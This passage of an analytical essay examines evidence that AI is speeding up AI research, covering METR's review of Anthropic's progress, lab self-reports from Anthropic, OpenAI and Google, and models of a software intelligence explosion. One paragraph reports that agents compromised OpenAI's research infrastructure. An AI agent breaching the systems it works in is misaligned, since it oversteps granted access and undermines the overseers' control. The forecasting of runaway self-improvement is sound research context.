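| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The calculation also combines figures from different times. The 1.9 is an average over the year from October 2025, while the 80% describes October 2026. If other factors mattered more at the start of that year, AI's average contribution over the full period was below 1.7. Its contribution now could be above 1.7 if the speed-up has been growing.

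This speed-up comes from AI helping researchers and falls well short of the automation in Patel's first forecast. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### Why twice the progress may need ten times the labour

Anthropic's staff estimate that AI helps them far more than these numbers. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

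The two figures may be compatible, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to speed up the researchers in order to double the company's progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reasoning has three stages:

1. Progress comes from using more computing power in training and from finding better methods. If both had contributed equally, one unit each, then doubling the total from two units to four while computing power still supplies one means that methods must supply three. They have to improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed twice as much as computing power, the answer would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
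2. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With computing power unchanged, finding methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. The range is four to nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she thinks the figure might be about ten.

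She means that researchers would work as if they had ten days for every calendar day, which is more valuable than having ten times as many people. Anthropic probably could not have got the same effect by hiring.

The agreement between her ten and the staff's 12 is weaker support than it looks. Her answer depends on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally, and she says that substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible. If 2 is replaced with the AI-attributed 1.7, and methods and computing power contribute equally, the second stage falls to about six. But her calculation shows that someone can believe the polls without expecting Anthropic's models to improve 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up still has to wait for chips.

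### A faster pace or a single jump?

The most obvious alternative to a lasting acceleration is that Anthropic made one big improvement. Its newer Mythos models are larger than the Opus models that used to be its best. A bigger model gives a company an immediate gain in capability, but the company might then go on improving at its old rate. A straight line through the scores from before and after the bigger model would be steeper than the old trend, even without a lasting acceleration.

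Anthropic said that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, the first of these models, came from "human research, not AI assistance". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the model's scores, quotes the passage. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who had worked with an earlier and weaker generation of models. If much of the rise since October 2025 is a jump that people produced, AI contributed less to the year's progress as a whole.

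The unreleased models continue the steeper trend, and adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a jump at Mythos with no change in the rate afterwards.

But there may have been both a jump and a faster rate. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the rate afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, raised this to 1.69. These are one person's estimates, made with Claude's help, but they suggest that a jump explains only part of the 1.9 figure and that the rate still rose substantially. If AI caused 80% of an increase to 1.63, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.5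 times the earlier one.

There are also very few data points. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same underlying models, which would make them poor independent evidence. Each scores within 1.6 or 1.7 points of its public counterpart, a difference equal to three weeks of progress at the current rate. The trend also depends on which models are included. A line through the recent Opus models alone rises by 34.8 points a year. That pace cannot last long if the Mythos trend is only 27 to 29 points a year, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may be using Mythos to train the Opus models, which would let them catch up quickly and then slow down.

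dprkay's own conclusion is that METR is right about a doubling, but that it is recent, and that the rate for much of 2026 was more like 1.5. This would suit Patel better than a steady 1.9, because his loop needs the effect to keep growing. With so few models and such wide error bars, the data cannot distinguish a rate that is still rising from one that rose once.

### Did Anthropic merely catch up with OpenAI?

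The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, proposes a cause other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's public index shows that the best models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not begin to improve about twice as fast until late 2025.

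So each company has doubled its rate of improvement once. If AI assistance had doubled a rate that reasoning models had already doubled, the best models would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist points out that they aren't. Nobody credited AI with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The same large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than AI assistance, may explain the similar change at Anthropic a year later.

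This objection is the most damaging because it accepts METR's measurement and disputes only the cause. It might also help explain the drop to 1.4, since rivals that sped up in 2024 would raise the earlier rate. The objection is partly compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could have started Anthropic's acceleration, and AI assistance could have taken over during 2026 without a further change in the trend. METR believes something like this, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so there is no public evidence to persuade an outsider who finds nostalgebraist's account simpler.

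### Training to the test

Anthropic could also raise its AECI scores by training its models for the kinds of tasks in the index, most of which come from its own benchmarks. dprkay adds that training responds to benchmarks and benchmark makers respond to new models, which alone could produce straight lines.

METR's comparison with other developers offers a partial defence, since one explanation of the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Even then, the problem would remain if Anthropic did more tuning after October 2025, though a constant amount would affect both periods alike. The measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning would be a better check, but few are public.

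Even without deliberate tuning, the index covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work because a machine has to be able to grade them. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for much the same reason, and says the link between its scores and broader ability is uncertain.

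### The threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Whether the number is above or below two matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. The policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra, under the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

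According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read a private version of the company's risk report, which was less definite. The report's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x.

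METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment and the policy to mean that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

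Her case is reasonable but not conclusive. The condition about causes requires only plausibility, which METR's 80% easily satisfies. The condition about speed is harder to meet, because the policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate and METR used an average over 19 months. METR warns that this earlier period may have been unusually slow, in which case a fair comparison would give less than two. But the policy also counts what Anthropic expects, and Anthropic thinks it may imminently reach a doubling, which is close to expecting one.

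### What Patel's summary leaves out

Patel says that METR credits AI with most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. This matches METR's central estimates, but he leaves out parts of the finding that affect how far it can be relied on.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares Anthropic's speed with its speed a year ago, and Cotra compares it with the previous twelve months. Neither gives METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025. The difference matters if that period included a slow stretch, as METR suspects it may have.

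The result is also limited to well-specified tasks. This does little to weaken Patel's claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research, since much of the engineering in AI research is well specified, but it matters a great deal for his claim about every other field. A company could double its rate of progress on tasks that a machine can grade without getting closer to an AI that edits videos well.

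The redactions affect all of METR's conclusions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, which bears on whether Patel's loop will continue. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

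Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

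### A check on public models

METR's capability update of 20 November does not depend on Anthropic's permission in the same way, because Kinniment and colleagues tested public models. Its results can also be roughly compared with AECI. The time horizon, METR's measure of task length, used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That is an increase from 1.7 to three doublings a year, or a factor of 1.75.

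The two measures are comparable because, as dprkay notes, steady growth on an index like AECI corresponds to steady doubling of the time horizon. For this reason, Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon when it tests whether progress has sped up. The factor of 1.75 is close to METR's 1.9 for Anthropic and comes from different tasks, so the acceleration is unlikely to be an artifact of Anthropic's benchmarks.

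But the time horizon follows the best models from any company, including OpenAI's reasoning models, whose progress sped up in 2024. nostalgebraist would expect it to grow faster if a new training method had reached one company and then another. Tests of public models can show that AI is improving faster, but the evidence about why is in the companies' own records.

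## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report about themselves

METR estimated that AI caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. Patel supports this estimate with figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about themselves in September. A month later, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. The companies measured different things, including lines of code, the share of research that AI leads, and the price of the computing their researchers use. Estimating the pace of progress from any of these measures requires further assumptions.

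### Eight times as much code

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it takes evidence from inside the companies. Its most quoted evidence was that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added, on average, eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's shared programs as in 2021–2024. The multiple had been 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in early 2026. The average covers everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few very heavy users of AI could account for much of the increase.

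Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research. He wanted to know how much faster researchers would have to work, at every part of their job, to get as much done as they now do with AI. His simplest model treats research as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues:

research output = √(code × other work)

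Both quantities are relative to their level before AI. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In this model they should keep doing so however fast coding becomes, so they produce eight times as much code in the same hours, while their other work stays at 1. Output rises to √(8 × 1), or about 2.8 times its old level.

The answer hardly changes if extra code is useless unless the rest of the work keeps up. Researchers would then spend less of their time coding, and the extra time for other work would make up for the lower value of the code. Suppose they now write code 23 times faster but spend only 17% of their day on it instead of 50%. They still produce about eight times as much code, and they have 1.66 times as much time for everything else (83% of the day instead of 50%). A version of the model in which the two kinds of work are poor substitutes takes the harmonic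 mean of 8 and 1.66, which is about 2.7.

Kwa's result depends more on how much the new lines are worth. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten programmers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the eightfold rise, since AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the increase was 2.5-fold. But people also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that the new code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value.

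Like Cotra, Kwa then converts researcher speed into the speed of progress. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that progress rises with researcher speed to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. The table applies both formulas to three assumptions about the code.

| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researcher speed | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8.0× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
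| It takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| It takes 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is nearly worthless | 2.7× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

So eight times as much code could mean that Anthropic's research was progressing 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's own central estimate is that coding agents made researchers about 2.5 times as fast, and he thinks a figure below two is unlikely. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His estimate would be higher if it included any help AI gives with work other than coding. Rush thought no single measure can show what is happening at this stage.

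The exponent of 0.55 is also a guess, and other guesses differ widely. Anthropic has said that the productivity gain it observed would have to be roughly ten times larger to double its overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speed-up of about 40 times and finds it far too high. Its own guess is about five times, and it interprets the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight. If progress follows a fixed power of researcher speed, a 2.8-fold speed-up would multiply progress by about 1.6 using Redwood's guess, 1.4 using the AI Futures Project's model and 1.2 using the 40-fold figure.

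In April, Anthropic said that its speed-up from AI was well short of a lasting doubling, and that most of it was in engineering rather than research judgment. Every row of the table, including the code figures, is consistent with this more modest account.

### The quarter of the work that Claude "leads"

The September figure is more relevant to Patel's forecast because it covers research and development as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. In August, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, kept the quotation marks around "leads". The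 word needs care, because leading a piece of work involves more than writing the code for it. The Decoder reports that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, so much of that code must be for projects that people lead.

Patel calls this a post about "AI uplift", but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds the work up. Suppose Claude takes over 26 of every 100 tasks that people used to do, without taking any of their time. They can then finish the original 100 in 74% of the time, which makes the team about 1.35 times as fast. Now suppose people still do their 100 tasks, while Claude does another 35 that nobody would have bothered with. Claude's share is again 26%, since 35 is 26% of 135, but the company gains only the value of those extra tasks. The speed-up could also be much larger than 1.35 times, because Claude may greatly speed up the other 74% without leading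 any of it.

The steepness of the rise is also hard to interpret, because any count of the work that AI leads depends on where one draws the line between leading and helping. If many projects were just short of that line in February, a moderately better model could have moved many of them across it at once. The share grew at least 26-fold in six months, but it cannot grow even fourfold again without exceeding 100%. To follow what happens after it reaches that limit, Anthropic will need another measure, such as the time people still spend on each project.

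Anthropic's own staff produced these figures. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them the same kind of access as its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measures like these.

Anthropic has reasons to want a high number and reasons to want a low one. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and evidence that AI is rapidly taking over AI research strengthens that case. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, in what *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes as possibly the biggest such sale ever, and the same evidence may appeal to investors. But the threshold in its safety policy gives Anthropic a reason to put the overall speed-up below two. A high share of work led by Claude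 and a modest speed-up suit all of these interests. This makes the planned outside checks more valuable, though it doesn't make either number wrong.

### Seven thousand dollars a day

Patel's figure from OpenAI is for its researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. He writes that the heaviest tenth of users went from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The $7,000 figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, and is for the researcher at the 90th percentile. That person uses more than nine tenths of their colleagues do, so the average within the top tenth must be higher. The median researcher used a little over $600 a day.

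OpenAI calculates these amounts at API prices, which outside customers pay to use its models. Seven thousand dollars a day comes to $1.75 million over a 250-day working year, but OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, and the researchers pay nothing. The amount is still some evidence that the agents are useful, since OpenAI could have sold that computing power to customers or used it for training.

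The figures still measure an input to research, not its results. A sevenfold rise could come from running twice as many agents, letting each run twice as long, and switching to a model that costs 1.75 times as much per hour. The researcher might get seven times as much done, or might get the same answer as before with more checking. Since the figures count tokens, an agent that keeps trying the same failed repair can add as much to the total as one that finds the bug.

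OpenAI's measure of running time has the same weakness. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent left running for 16 hours overnight counts as two days of work, whatever it produces. OpenAI also calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including managers and people who maintain the infrastructure.

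Greater use of agents does not always bring faster progress. In the same summer that its researchers' use of agents rose sharply, OpenAI stopped some of the training that would have improved its best models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59% in the following week, though other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

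### What OpenAI's agents achieved

OpenAI also published some measures of results, which are more informative than the spending figures. Its researchers were adding code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

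OpenAI's researchers also ask other people for less technical help. Posts have declined in one of the company's main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the questions. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents remove some of the delay from bugs and fiddly details that Greenblatt described to Patel.

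The best evidence is the success rate on tasks that researchers gave to agents in the course of their work. This rate generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge success. But a human had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed much of the open-ended work on which METR found models weakest, so the rising success rate may apply mainly to work that is easy to check.

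OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, and their technical help and monitoring of training runs grew notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens they wrote. Counting tokens makes planning look small, because deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than writing its code. But OpenAI states separately that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

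OpenAI concludes only that these figures fit a widespread impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It gives no number for the overall speed-up, and it warns that progress probably won't rise as fast as the measures it published. As agents take over some tasks, the ones they can't do take up more of the researchers' time and delay the rest. Patel says there is a lot of evidence that AI is "already dramatically speeding up" progress, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes about its own work.

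In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI publicly promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In this post it announced that, "according to our measurements", it had met the goal, and said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also sells the coding agents whose popularity it was describing. Fortune (2026) called the post unusually granular and noted that it appeared under the company's name rather than any author's. OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay on recursive self-improvement the same day, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) suggested that the phrase was "their new AGI".

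### Google's steady line

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states its main finding in a heading: "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work but people remain involved. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process, from an idea to a better model, which could take about as long as before even if AI made coding or data analysis much faster.

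Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. An internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

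The 88% figure is less decisive than it sounds because it counts changes that a person guided with one remark alongside changes that a person mostly wrote. If the other 12% used to take an average amount of human time and now take none, coding as a whole would be about 1.14 times as fast. The true gain could be much larger if most of the steering is brief. The index is better evidence because it tracks the models themselves, but a speed-up of 10% or 20% would still be very hard to see in a trend drawn through a few models.

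Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published soon afterwards, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is a looser idea than AI doing the research by itself.

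He and the October report could both be right. The latest gains may have come after the period the report covers. Or AI may be doing a lot of the work without speeding up progress, because improvements have become harder to find and the lab would otherwise have slowed down. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress. A company that releases four models a year, each three points better than the last, improves at the same rate as one that releases two, each six points better.

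The two statements also had different purposes. Google assessed automated research in the part of its safety report about losing control of AI, where rapid acceleration would have been a warning sign and a reason for more precautions, whereas in an interview about Gemini's quicker releases the same acceleration is an achievement. Without figures from Kavukcuoglu, it is hard to tell whether Google changed its position in those weeks or only its emphasis.

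### Could all three companies be right?

| Company | What it counted | Period | Its view of the overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development led by Claude: over 26% | August 2026 | Much faster because of AI, but not yet doubled |
| OpenAI | Use of agents, number of experiments, success on tasks | January to August 2026 | Meaningfully faster, with no number |
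| Google | Code changes that need a person (about 88%), and an index of capability | Up to October 2026 | No significant acceleration |

The companies disagree less than it appears from their headline figures, since none of them reported a doubling due to AI. Google's 88% is also compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because someone at Google who corrects an agent once has contributed to a code change, while Anthropic might reasonably regard a similar project as led by Claude.

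Google's index has risen at a steady rate, while METR found that Anthropic's accelerated. Both companies have AI write most of their code, so if that were enough to speed up research substantially, Google's models should have begun to improve faster too. Anthropic may get more out of its agents, because its models are better at research or because its staff have reorganised their work around them. That would fit Patel's forecast, since Google could catch up by doing the same. Or Anthropic's acceleration may have come largely from something else, such as the later arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist proposed. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but Google's experience up to October shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without a visible change in how fast its models improve.

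## How fast would automated research go? The claim of six years' progress in one

None of the three companies reports that AI has doubled its rate of progress. Patel expects far more than a doubling once AI can do the research by itself. In his reply to critics, he said that one year would then bring as much progress as there is between GPT-3 and GPT-6, starting from "a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8".

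OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and GPT-6 Astra was out by 6 September 2026, when Willison mentioned its release. To make that much progress in one year, AI would have to improve at roughly six times its average speed over those six and a quarter years. METR's estimate of the speedup for Anthropic is about twofold.

The two multiples have different baselines, and adjusting for this narrows the gap. Epoch AI's index suggests that the pace of progress was steady until 2024 and then doubled. If so, the six years contain about four years at the old pace and two at double that pace, which equals about eight years of progress at the old pace. A company already moving at the doubled pace makes two years of that progress each year, so it would need to speed up fourfold rather than sixfold to make all of it in one year.

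But much of the progress since GPT-3 came from chips, and nobody expects six years' growth in chips to fit into one. Companies have been increasing the computing power behind their best models about fourfold a year, which is two doublings. If better methods contributed equally, six years brought 12 doublings from chips and 12 from methods. To fit all 24 into one year, with chips supplying their usual two, methods would have to supply 22, which is 11 times their usual rate.

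Cotra's rule that discovery rises with the square root of research labour implies that researchers would have to work about 120 times as fast as they did without AI, and even faster as the easy discoveries ran out. She estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

### The standard model of the loop

Whether AI could supply that much labour depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Most forecasts use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) how people have adapted it to AI. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that when S doubles, a model needs half as much computing to do the same work. Let R be research effort. Then

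dS/dt = c × R^λ × S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, a team four times as large gets only twice as much done. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of what already exists.

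While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, R rises with S, because software that needs half the computing lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with S, and including the number of chips in c, gives

dS/dt = c × S^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, c × S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves. So a fully automated loop speeds up when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, and slows down when they are below 1.

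Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and r = 1.2, this factor is 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time. With r = 0.7, it is 2^0.3, or 1.23, so each doubling takes about 23% more time.

These small percentages compound. If better methods normally double software quality every six months, and automation initially makes this six times faster, the first doubling takes one month. The table shows the model's predictions from there, with β = 1.

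| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in the first year | Time to reach 22 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 6.4 | about 35 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 12 | 22 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | more than 22 | 7.4 months |

A loop with r = 0.7 still produces more than six doublings in its first year, against the usual two, but that is far short of the 22 in Patel's claim. If r were exactly 1, the first doubling would have to take about 17 days for 22 to fit into a year. His claim therefore requires either an r above 1 or an extremely fast start.

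The 1.2 case in the table is somewhat generous. With β = 1, it requires λ = 1.2, so doubling the research effort would more than double the output. Ord keeps λ at 1 or below because extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. A higher value makes sense only if better software also makes each AI researcher smarter, which is possible. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and 22 doublings take just under 12 months.

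With r at 1.2 and β at 1, the model also predicts infinitely good software after 7.7 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally. Something missing from the model, such as a limit to how efficient software can get, must slow progress before then. The equation also leaves out the time needed to train a new AI model, and it treats research effort as a single quantity when research needs both labour and chips. It may be too cautious in one respect because, as Ord points out, it describes an explosion in efficiency, with ever more copies of AI researchers, and ignores the chance to make them more intelligent.

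### What is the value of r?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by that of the research effort behind it. If efficiency doubled 1.2 times while effort doubled once, r would be 1.2. Both rates are hard to measure, especially the growth in effort, because companies don't publish how many people worked on each improvement.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, and higher in some other kinds of software. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, likewise says that r could be below one but that there is a good chance it is higher.

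Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values for r, for the speed at which automated research would start, and for how far software is from its limits. They found a roughly 60% chance that automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one, and a 20% chance of more than ten. The odds for Patel's six years must lie between 20% and roughly 60%. These odds apply only once AI can do all the research, so they don't measure how likely that is to happen by 2030.

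A newer worry is that the historical estimates of r are too high. Some inventions help more in larger training runs, and past runs grew a great deal. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an intelligence explosion, because software would improve much faster than anyone could add chips.

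Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before the scale has changed much. In his invented example, though, it would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, because a gain of 3.3 times is 1.7 doublings and a gain of 2.5 times is only 1.3. The example isn't evidence that r is that low, but it shows that a modest error in measuring progress is enough to reverse the prediction when the middle estimate is so close to the threshold.

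Companies have the data to do this better, and Davidson asks them to publish it. Two METR researchers make the same request in a note (METR, 2026) about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They say the most uncertain relationship in their model is the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they call their estimates of its parameters very loose.

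### A million researchers and the same chips

Automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments. A company with a million automated researchers might produce a thousand times as many ideas and still have to test them on the machines it already owns. The researchers would have to wait their turn to run experiments, and using more chips to run additional researchers would leave fewer for those experiments.

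Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If it is 1 or more, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the chips limit how fast research can go, however much labour is added. The table shows how much faster a company would find better methods with more labour and the same chips, assuming the two inputs mattered equally at the start.

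| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 (Cotra's assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8× | 2.7× | 3.2× |
| 100 times | 2.0× | 5.3× | 10× |
| 1,000 times | 2.0× | 8.3× | 32× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 16× | no ceiling |

For Patel's six years' progress in one, methods would have to improve 11 times as fast. At an elasticity of 1, this takes about 120 times as much labour. At 0.8 it takes about 11,000 times as much, and at 0.5 no amount of labour is enough.

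In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first treated all research computing alike and found that labour and chips replace each other easily, with an elasticity well above 1. They then allowed for the growing size of the best models, which means that the same chips can run fewer full-scale experiments. This time they found that labour and chips are complements, so extra labour is of little use without extra chips. Which result applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and Whitfill and Wu could not settle that.

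More recently, METR found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. Davidson argues that this counts against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, which is that extra labour barely helps. If AI alone raised Anthropic's overall pace to 1.7 times its old level, and chips and methods had contributed equally before, then methods must have improved about 2.4 times as fast as before, which is already above the table's ceiling for an elasticity of 0.5.

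Davidson adds that the result does not test the moderate views he finds more plausible, on which chips would stop the speed-up only at several times today's pace. The arithmetic supports him here too. Finding methods 2.4 times as fast takes about six times the labour at an elasticity of 1 and about seven times at 0.8, a difference too small for surveys of staff productivity to detect. But the labour required for Patel's year differs almost a hundredfold between the two elasticities, so a company whose research was going very well could still not know how close it was to the limit set by chips.

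The METR note reaches a similar position from the theory. It lists shortages of data, chips for training, chips for running the models, and experiments as reasons an acceleration might not last. It also mentions that AI might get better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. The note does not treat the evidence for any of these as overwhelming, and says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

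Other research can also relieve a shortage of chips, by making them cheaper or by making the economy richer so it can buy more. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled both effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation kept advancing quickly enough. But six years is much longer than Patel's one year. Even if the automation had been complete in November 2026, the singularity could arrive as late as 2032 in this simulation.

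### How long one turn of the loop takes

Training new models causes a second delay, which more chips would only partly solve. A model can write far faster than any person, but it gains most new abilities only when its developer trains the next version, which takes weeks or months. If each generation of AI has to wait for a training run before it can use what the last one discovered, the length of those runs limits how fast AI can improve itself.

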